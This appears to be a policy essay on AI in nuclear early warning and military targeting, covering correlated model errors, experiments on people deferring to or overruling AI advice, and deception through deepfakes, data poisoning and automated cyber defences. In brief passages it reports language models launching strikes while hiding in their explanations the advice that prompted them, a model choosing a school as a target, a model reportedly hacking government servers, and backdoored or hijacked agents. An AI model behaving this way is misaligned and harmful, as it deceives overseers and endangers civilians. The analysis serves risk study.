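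Two detectors' errors correlate when a single fault can affect both. Two image classifiers that read the same satellite feed could both mistake sunlit cloud for a rocket plume, as the Soviet system apparently did in 1983. Two language models could both repeat a false report whose origin had been lost. The American rule that two sources must rely on different physical principles guards against this, so a second AI model reading the same infrared data should not count as a second source.

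Disagreement between the detectors is more reliable evidence than agreement. If one raises an alert and the other does not, the chance of attack is about 1 in 10,000, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.5. This fits the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which officers rejected largely because satellites and radars had detected nothing. The calculation assumes that the detector that raised no alert is working. Officers would have to confirm this, because a jammed or broken sensor would also raise no alert.

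### How often models make the same mistake

The models in the nuclear games disagreed a good deal, but those games had no correct answers. On questions with known answers, language models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

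Statisticians convert such a correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of models. For three models with a correlation of 0.56 the result is 1.4. Adding models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The number describes how much independent information a panel holds and does not predict how accurate its majority will be.

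Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Shared failures on hard questions explained only 7 per cent of the shortfall in accuracy, with difficulty measured by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed on each question.

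Buying the second system from a different company is a common precaution, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at about 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one company's range. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models were wrong much more often.

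Two further measurements come from tasks closer to warning. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to look for a fairly rare kind of software and reports a correlation of about 0.52, which makes the 0.5 in the two-detector example look realistic. But that figure covers all the models' answers, including the correct ones, so the errors alone may correlate less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of that correlation would appear in any group of forecasters, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all their forecasts wrong in the same direction.

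Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts by one model are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes if their errors correlate at 0.3. League and Dawson compare the practice to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Five matching answers from Gemini would show that its advice is stable, but the advice could still be wrong.

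None of these studies used missile tracks or drone images, so specialised classifiers might share more or fewer errors than language models do. Armed forces could measure this by running both systems on the same labelled test data and counting the cases both get wrong, but no such results are public.

### Ways to combine the answers

Majority voting needs at least three systems, and it helps less than people expect. In one of Kohli's three tests, the panel of nine was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. In the other two, the best member beat the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98 per cent of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote because models that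 were wrong tended to pick the same wrong option. By contrast, the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test were right 93 per cent of the time by majority vote, compared with an average of 92 per cent individually.

Under a worst-case rule, officers act on the most alarming answer. With the two detectors above, acting on an alert from either would cut missed attacks from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent if their errors were independent, but only to 0.5 per cent if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. False alarms would rise from 0.1 per cent to between 0.15 and 0.2 per cent. In nuclear warning, the rule is acceptable for minor steps that officers can reverse, such as waking a duty team, but far too risky for a launch. In conventional targeting, the worst case is usually a strike on civilians, so the same rule would work as a veto. If any system labelled a building a school, the strike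 would stop, even if four others labelled it a barracks.

Another option is to give more weight to systems with better records. Kohli tested such methods and found that they recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the weights were set using the correct answers. Weighting can reduce the influence of a poor model but cannot produce an answer that none of the models gave. It also requires a record of past accuracy, and none exists for judging whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war. Target analysts could build one for their own systems by comparing labels with later evidence from the ground, but they would have to start again whenever a vendor replaced its model.

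Hossain and colleagues found that no single rule works best everywhere. Discounting agreement among models that usually fail together helps when most models share an error, while looking for support from outside a small group helps when the faults lie within that group. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to choose the rule before applying it to new cases. In eight further sets of factual questions, this procedure picked a simple majority vote every time.

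Finally, the systems could refer every conflict to a person. Kohli's main test gives a rough estimate of how well this would work. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions. The majority was wrong on 280 questions, and the models were split on 251 of these. A person who reviewed every split would therefore have had a chance to correct about 90 per cent of the errors, but would have had to review two-thirds of the questions. Routine military data might produce fewer conflicts, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. The other 29 errors were unanimous and would have passed without review. Only random checks of unanimous answers would reveal them.

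## Do people defer to the machine or overrule it?

When systems give conflicting outputs, or a system's output conflicts with other evidence, the person deciding can err by following the machine when it is wrong or overruling it when it is right. Researchers have tested how often people make each mistake, mostly in conventional targeting tasks and occasionally in simulated nuclear crises. Some found that people deferred strongly to the machine, and others found that people distrusted it. In one experiment, the machine's output made no measurable difference.

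### A nuclear warning that contradicts the evidence

The experiment closest to nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis. The student showed 113 participants five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

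One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the student had written it in advance. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The assessments were reliable all four times for one of the two AI groups, while the other group got one that was plainly wrong, giving a very high risk in a calm situation.

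In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a nuclear attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people whose AI had been reliable, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen it fail. These percentages fit 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about eight extra launches, and about two-thirds of the people with a reliable AI declined to strike.

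The AI assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators that participants could see, so it gave them no new facts to justify changing their minds. But no group received the same advice from a human analyst. People might have followed a confident analyst just as readily, in which case the experiment measured deference to advice rather than to machines. Also, 68 per cent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. The student thought real leaders might be more vigilant and more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but that stress and years of good experience with a system could also make them defer more.

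A second arm replaced the participants with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each model ten times in each condition. Without the AI assessment, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With an assessment that had been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited alarming indicators and did not mention the assessment, although the same indicators had led to no launches without it. These explanations were unfaithful in the same way as those that omit a hint. Both models are long out of date and ten runs are very few, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They do suggest testing whether a model that reviews another's warning may simply adopt the first model's conclusion and hide this in its explanation.

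### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study of conventional targeting, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This is according to its abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduces (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). For the study, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

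The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes simulated scenarios in which participants assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human intelligence officers. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

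For conventional targeting, this result deserves much more weight than the thesis, because the sample was large and military and the interface resembled a real one. But it shows which source people preferred, not whether they trusted either source the right amount. If officers approved 80 per cent of the unjustified strikes that human analysts proposed and 70 per cent of those that software proposed, they would show aversion to the software on this measure and still approve far too many of its mistakes. A lower approval rate also doesn't prove that the distrust was excessive, since that depends on whether the software was less accurate than the analysts.

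The thesis compared AI advice with no advice, while the Israeli experiments compared it with human advice, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. A person could easily give some weight to a machine's warning and still give more to a colleague's.

### Tasks with a known answer

Three other experiments used tasks with a correct answer, so the researchers could count mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had used to study trust in AI.

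Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and members of the public 9.0 per cent. These appear to be shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice. The rates estimated with a statistical model for rounds with wrong advice only were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

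Kahn and colleagues also reported algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45 per cent of the public's, counting every failure to switch to a correct recommendation. This measure probably overstates distrust. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, close to the roughly 520 easy rounds with AI advice that the study's design should have produced, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have kept their first answer because they were confident in their own judgement.

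The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while AI and human advisers had almost equal influence. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the description carried no information because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice separately.

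*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

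When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The participants' initial judgements were usually right, so the robot, which disagreed at random, was usually wrong when it contradicted them. Its agreement was also random, but it raised their confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

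In an Australian experiment, simulated image-recognition labels seemed to have no effect on officer cadets' decisions to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 cadets films of people approaching a military patrol, some carrying a weapon and others a phone or camera. The cadets controlled a remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The cadets could see the object themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. With only 12 films per cadet, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

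### What could reconcile the results

The table sets out two differences in design that may explain much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared AI advice with | Could people check the advice? | Response to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear thesis | No advice | Yes, against 25 indicators | Nearly a third followed a false warning |
| Israeli targeting | Advice from human analysts | More easily once it came with added detail | Less approval than for human advice |
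| West Point | Advice from human analysts | Yes, against the picture, in easy rounds | Little deference to wrong advice |
| Simulated drone mission | The person's own first answer | No, the marked picture had gone | Majority gave way |
| Australian films | No labels | Yes, on the film | No measurable effect |

People deferred most when they could not check the advice. The tasks and samples differed too much for a strict comparison of the rates, but the same pattern appears within the drone experiments. In the first, participants who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their original answer at 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. Armed forces often use software where nobody can see the answer directly, such as when it fuses data from dozens of sources, so experiments with a visible aircraft or rifle may understate deference in those settings.

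Higher stakes are another possible explanation. Horowitz and Kahn describe earlier research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, and the Israeli participants were most averse to them when a strike threatened many civilians. The thesis's results do not fit this pattern, since the stakes in its nuclear scenario were extremely high. But a participant who wanted to prevent a catastrophe could have either held back to avoid starting a war or launched in the hope of limiting an attack.

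Military experience might also protect people against false advice. The most deferential participants were civilians, and the West Point cadets made fewer such errors than the public. But the public scored only 52 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets scored 77 per cent, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in errors remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets' greater knowledge of AI did not explain it either. The researchers suggest that military education may have helped, but they did not test what caused the difference. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, and cadets aged about 22 may not behave like officers with 20 years of service.

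In the nine-country survey, over-reliance on AI was most common among people who knew a little about it, rather than those who knew nothing. This group tended to overestimate their understanding. Enthusiasm for AI may also contribute to over-reliance. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and synthetic faces in which people who viewed AI positively appeared more likely to be misled by it.

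Of these experiments, only the thesis let people build trust in one system by learning how its earlier assessments had turned out. Four correct assessments are weak evidence, though, because a system that errs one time in five would still get four in a row right 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Real operators may see thousands of correct outputs, which gives them better grounds for trust but less practice at noticing errors.

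Time pressure is the least studied of these factors in military settings. Gupta's opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026) cites experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which ordinary users followed a wrong AI answer about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty AI rather than override it. Tripling the odds would raise a 50 per cent chance of deferring to 75 per cent. Everyone in the thesis had the same time limit, so its results cannot show whether participants would have resisted the false warning with ten minutes to think.

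Commanders can also put operators under pressure that surveys do not reproduce. War on the Rocks (2026) discusses press reports that Israeli operators spent little time reviewing targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, and argues that approval can become a formality in such conditions. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If that is right, an operator who approved a weak recommendation may have been following a rule rather than trusting the machine too much. Participants in these experiments also decided alone, whereas in group exercises and real headquarters, colleagues can influence how much people trust or doubt the system.

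Finally, people may treat advice to use force differently from advice to hold back. In both drone experiments, those who had first identified enemies were more likely to reverse their judgement than those who had first identified civilians, so participants gave way more readily when the robot's answer favoured restraint. The Israeli participants' reluctance to approve strikes fits this pattern, but the nuclear thesis shows that this reluctance has limits. The thesis did not include the reverse case, in which a machine advises calm while the visible evidence looks threatening.

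Officers' stated attitudes are consistent with this. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying nine features of an imagined AI system. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for a system that collected intelligence, significantly higher than for one used in strikes. Trust also rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for the highest precision. These are opinions about hypothetical systems, and officers might act differently when facing a real alert.

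### When more reliance is an improvement

Neither deference nor distrust is good or bad in itself. When a person and a machine disagree about a question with two possible answers, the share of correct final decisions is:

correct decisions = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

Here q is the share of disagreements in which the machine is right, a is the share of its right answers that people accept, and w is the share of its wrong answers that they accept.

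Accepting more of the machine's answers can make people's decisions better or worse, depending on how often the machine is right when they disagree with it. Suppose people accept 30 per cent of its answers, right or wrong, and a new display raises this to 70 per cent. If the machine is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, correct decisions rise from 38 to 62. If it is right in only 20, they fall from 62 to 38. A display that raised acceptance of only the right answers would improve decisions in both cases.

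People may fail to distinguish reliable advice from unreliable advice. In a US Army Research Laboratory experiment described in *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019), online players of a strategy game could consult an AI adviser. Some versions always recommended the best move, and others contained deliberate errors. Players went against the advice in two-thirds of their decisions, regardless of how many errors it contained. They had to open the advice themselves, so some may never have read it, but whether or not they did, players with the flawless version scored fewer points than they could have.

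Tests of 2026 systems show that either deferring to the machine or overruling it can be a mistake. In an Air Force planning test, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the best software made fewer errors than military professionals, so routinely overruling it would have made the plans worse. In a test by the American start-up Vals AI, leading models chose targets from drone and satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school in Minab as a target in 70 per cent of runs of one scenario, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, and following that advice would have been disastrous.

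Overruling a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Trying to reduce automation bias simply by teaching crews to distrust their systems could make such errors more likely.

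The formula also weights all mistakes equally, although a needless nuclear strike is far worse than a needless alert. Researchers should therefore report wrong launches and wrongly ignored warnings separately, along with overall accuracy.

### What explanations change

The Israeli experiments offer the most relevant evidence on explanations. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of recommendations. Shereshevsky goes further, reporting that the extra detail eliminated the gap between AI and human sources.

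The gap in approval may have closed because the detail helped people recognise the machine's sound recommendations, which would be good news. It may also have closed because people accepted more of the machine's bad recommendations or became stricter with human analysts. To tell these apart, researchers would need to plant errors in some recommendations and count how many people approved those strikes with and without an explanation. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account reports such a count.

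An explanation can also usefully reduce trust if it reveals a fault that people recognise, as it did in the husky-and-wolf experiment by showing that the classifier relied on snow. A plausible explanation of a wrong answer could instead increase trust in that answer.

Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the best designs make people examine the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A targeting officer may therefore find a link to a recent photograph of the building more useful than a paragraph on why the software classified it as a barracks.

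### Training with planted failures

Instructors can also let people see the machine fail before they have to rely on it. In the thesis, a single planted failure lowered the launch rate to the level of the group without AI. It also stopped the 67 per cent warning from significantly raising participants' own estimates of the danger. This is a striking effect for such a simple measure, and the method is worth testing on real warning crews.

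However, the experiment cannot show that the training improved judgement. Both the planted failure and the final test were false alarms, so participants only had to become more sceptical to do well. The experiment did not include a final crisis in which the AI correctly detected an attack that the visible indicators had missed. The same training might have led people to dismiss that warning too.

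The failure rate in training matters too. Participants saw one bad assessment in four. Operators who came to expect that rate from a detector that errs once in a thousand readings would overrule it far too often. Instructors could avoid this by telling crews the system's measured error rate and that the exercise deliberately includes more failures than normal service. They could also include false alarms, missed attacks and surprising but correct alerts, then score how well crews tell them apart.

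Such training may become more necessary as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has never seen its system fail has not practiced catching failures. How often crews would need a reminder is unknown, because the thesis tested people in the same session as the planted failure, not after months of correct alerts.

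## Can an adversary use the system to provoke an overreaction?

An adversary who can influence the system's data may be able to choose which error the crew sees and when, whereas training with planted failures prepares crews for accidental errors. The adversary might want to make a state strike when nobody is attacking it, or to make it dismiss a true warning. A third party might also try to set two other states against each other.

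Wartime forgeries are now common, but nearly all the publicly known cases involve videos and messages aimed at ordinary people. There is no public case of anyone deceiving a nuclear warning system through its AI, so claims about that danger are based on argument.

### Where deception can enter

| Entry point | What the decision maker would see | Independent evidence that could expose it | Public record |
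|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A confident result from a system with a good test record | A person examining the raw image, or a system trained on separately collected data | Laboratory demonstrations, but no known military case |
| Live sensor feeds | Tracks that match no real object, or an empty screen during an attack | A working sensor that relies on a different physical principle | A long history of decoys and jamming in conventional war |
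| Open-source material | Many posts, articles or images that seem to agree | The government's own imagery, or the earliest source of each claim | Many forgeries in recent wars |
| Messages or videos of leaders | A familiar face or voice announcing an attack or a surrender | A reply through a channel agreed beforehand, or the actual movements of forces | Several forgeries and hoaxes |

An adversary can plant misleading examples in a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned model can work normally in tests and fail only when a particular feature appears, so its good record would reassure the officer relying on it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that poisoning, electronic warfare and adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a model misread them) turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a weakness. Poisoning is a bigger concern for a model trained on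 pictures from the internet than for missile-warning software, which can be trained mostly on data from a state's own satellites and radars.

Faking a large missile attack through live sensors would be very hard, because infrared satellites and radars would have to show matching tracks. Blinding a sensor is easier and might hide a real attack, but losing the sensor would also cause alarm. Deception is easier in conventional targeting, where an analyst may see a decoy vehicle only in video from one drone.

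Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025, relayed in detail by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg) that American officials would try to confirm a nuclear attack with unclassified sources as well as secret ones. They might look at foreign leaders' latest statements, social media and local news. These sources could change what officials thought a real missile was for, even though they could not make one appear on radar.

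### Forged leaders

The best-known forgery of a leader in wartime failed within hours. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a false message from President Volodymyr Zelensky on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, urging Ukrainians to stop fighting. A deepfake, a video in which AI imitates a real person, showed him giving a similar message on Ukrainian websites. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) found that the video's metadata gave a creation time only two hours before its upload to Telegram. Zelensky quickly posted a denial, and Ukrainians mocked the video's poor picture and sound. Nothing suggests that any unit stopped fighting because of the messages.

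John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the fake video of Zelensky failed because it was unconvincing and he could reply quickly. Ukrainian officials had also been warning of such a fake for weeks, according to Michigan Public (2022). A better forgery of a leader who was out of contact might have deceived people for longer. Even then, it could not have started the countdown of a nuclear warning without a real or apparent launch.

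Other impostors have reached officials directly. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna held video calls with someone they took to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, until strange questions made them suspicious. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, think the comedians more likely reused clips of an old interview or altered the lip movements than generated a full deepfake. More recently, someone imitated the voice of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to seek information from his counterparts, according to Baig, in *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait*. Baig's warning that impostors could target officials with access to nuclear controls is speculative. Military orders require authentication codes, so a familiar voice alone should not be enough to launch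 a weapon.

Official accounts can also post synthetic recordings. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's own account posted a video of him addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The picture was real, but AI had generated the voice. An analyst who checked only the source would have learned that the message was authorised, but not that the voice was synthetic.

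### Making a state strike

A deceiver who wants a state to strike first has to produce evidence consistent with everything else its leaders can see. The easiest way is to misrepresent a real event. In Dumbacher's two hypothetical examples, an American leader watches a deepfake and then mistakes Russian missile tests for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on American allies. The satellites would be working correctly in both cases, so checking for a sensor fault would not help. The missiles' predicted impact points, or the absence of wider preparations for war, could expose the error.

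The closest real case involved an open accusation. In October 2022, after a series of Russian defeats, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had almost completed a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and would use it to frame Russia. CSIS's *Six Days in October* treats the episode as a nuclear crisis. *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (Bunn, 2022) reports that there was never any evidence for the accusation and that other countries widely dismissed it.

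*Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) relays an argument by the analyst Polina Sinovets that Russian President Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare an excuse for using a tactical nuclear weapon. Sinovets argues that he wanted to deter attacks on 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrawing from part of southern Ukraine. His motive is an inference, but the case shows that a state can spread a nuclear falsehood through its own diplomats, and that other governments can reject it when no evidence supports it.

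### When a third party is the deceiver

A third party can provoke an overreaction without breaking into a warning system if it can persuade one government that another has threatened it. In November 2008, while gunmen were attacking Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The Pakistani press later identified the caller as a jailed militant. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister believed an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious.

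Neither deception used generative AI. Both worked for a time because the message matched what its recipient already feared. A reply from the supposed sender was the quickest way to expose each one. AI would make it easier to imitate a minister's voice or to support one false story with dozens of seemingly independent reports.

A third party might also take control of a state's own software. The Standard's *Beyond the shadow war* argues that outsiders can covertly manipulate autonomous AI agents, for example with hidden instructions in material the agents read. If a hijacked agent attacked another country, the victim could correctly trace the attack to the owner's network and still be wrong about who ordered it. The hijacking might be visible only in the owner's internal logs, which a suspicious rival would have little reason to trust.

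### The liar's dividend and true warnings

Deception can also make people dismiss real warnings. In 1973 Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October, and Israeli analysts took the final build-up for another exercise. A state could weaken an AI-assisted warning system in a similar way, by causing harmless alerts until crews stopped taking alerts seriously.

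The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as forged because everyone knows forgeries exist. Bayes' rule shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose analysts put the chance that a country is mobilising for war at 1 in 100, and its leader then appears in a video announcing mobilisation. Suppose also that such a video would appear 90 per cent of the time if the country were mobilising. The table uses invented figures for how often a forged video would appear if the country were not mobilising.

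| Chance of a forged video when there is no mobilisation | Chance that the country is mobilising, given the video |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 8% |

The video could be genuine in any row. Analysts in the last row would still be right to doubt it, so urging them to be more trusting would not help. They would need separate evidence. If they also saw something 100 times as likely during a mobilisation as at other times, such as reservists boarding trains across the country, the probability would rise from 8 to 90 per cent.

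Netanyahu encountered this problem in March 2026, during the war with Iran. A trick of the light in a real press conference seemed to give him a sixth finger, and people online concluded that he was dead and that Israel was using AI to hide it. Netanyahu then posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands. One detection tool labelled the video 96.9 per cent AI-generated, while others classified it as real, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026).

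Ordinary checks did better than the detectors. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit, and its beams and shelves matched those in earlier footage of the room (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*). The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" still appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days. On 15 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards vowed to kill him if he was still alive, though the vow may have been mockery. There is no evidence that any government based a military decision on the rumour.

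A forged picture of a real event can be just as damaging to the truth. After the strike on the school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted an image of a child's bloodied backpack that AFP found was very likely AI-generated. Children did die in the strike, but anyone who wanted to deny it could cite the image as evidence that the deaths were made up.

In Gabon, opponents of President Ali Bongo called the video of his New Year's address a deepfake. A week after the address, in January 2019, soldiers attempted a coup. They said the address had deepened doubts about his fitness to govern, but Bongo had been seriously ill for months, so they had other reasons to act.

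Warning people about deepfakes may make them more likely to distrust real recordings. Twomey and colleagues analysed 1,231 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. They counted 60 that called real media fake and 11 that correctly identified a deepfake. The researchers searched only for tweets containing the word "deepfake", and far more real footage than forged footage was circulating, so these figures are not error rates. They also cite an experiment in which training helped people spot deepfakes but reduced their ability to recognise real media by 9 per cent. The equivalent for a warning crew would be a course that reduced false alarms but increased the number of real attacks the crew missed.

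### When automated cyber defences respond to each other

Two states can also provoke each other without either meaning to deceive. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how this could happen in proposals reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. The table shows an invented example in which a third party has secretly taken over a server in country B.

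| Step | In country A | In country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defensive software detects an intrusion coming from the server | Nobody notices anything |
| 2 | The software disables the server | A military communications link that uses the server fails |
| 3 | Staff read that the defence worked | Staff suspect that country A is cutting their communications before a strike |
| 4 | Networks come under attack, which seems to confirm the first alarm | Software retaliates, and commanders disperse aircraft |
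| 5 | Warning analysts see the aircraft move and recommend a higher alert | Analysts see the higher alert and take it for preparation to attack |

Both programs worked as their designers intended, and officers on each side have genuine evidence that the other side started it. Country B cannot see the intrusion that triggered country A's software, and country A doesn't know that the server carried military traffic. The first two steps could take seconds, while finding out who controlled the server might take days or weeks.

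The danger is greatest if the failed link also serves nuclear forces. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese specialist who contributed to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, points out that nuclear and conventional missions share some satellite communication channels. An officer who loses such a channel has to consider the worst explanation, even if the cause was a defensive program reacting to a criminal.

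Parts of this chain already exist. ThreatBeat's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes a promise in an American cyber strategy to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption", and disruption may reach beyond a country's own networks. It also describes an operation in which the attackers used AI to automate 80 to 90 per cent of their work against about 30 targets. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025.

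The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) recounts the news in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Australia is a close American ally, but a rival that discovered a similar intrusion in its own military network during a crisis might well have assumed that Washington ordered it.

No public case shows the whole chain from an automated defence to a military alert. China and the United States have treated years of cyber intrusions as routine espionage, which suggests that the step from a network attack to moving aircraft is a large one. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that predictions of AI-driven escalation have mostly rested on literature reviews and invented scenarios. It adds that software trained on past crises should rarely predict war, because wars are rare. This is somewhat reassuring for familiar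 events such as extra surveillance flights, but less so for an attack on a communications link, which has few precedents in the training data. The chain would also break at step 2 if country A's software could act only within its own networks.

### What AI adds to an old practice

States have always deceived each other, so AI matters only to the extent that it makes deception easier, faster or larger in scale. The clearest change is that deception is easier. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) argues that nearly any actor can now forge realistic audio and video of an opponent's leaders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* similarly argues that deception with language models requires much less expertise, which increases the number of possible deceivers. This matters most for third-party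 provocation, since a small group could now attempt forgeries that once needed an intelligence service.

AI has increased the scale of false information, but the effect is easy to exaggerate. By 1 April 2026, AFP had published more than 500 corrections of false information about the war in the Middle East, a rate it had never seen in such a crisis. Only a fifth to a quarter of them involved AI. The other falsehoods relied on older methods, which can take very little effort. One viral clip of a supposed drone attack on the American embassy in Riyadh showed an unrelated car accident.

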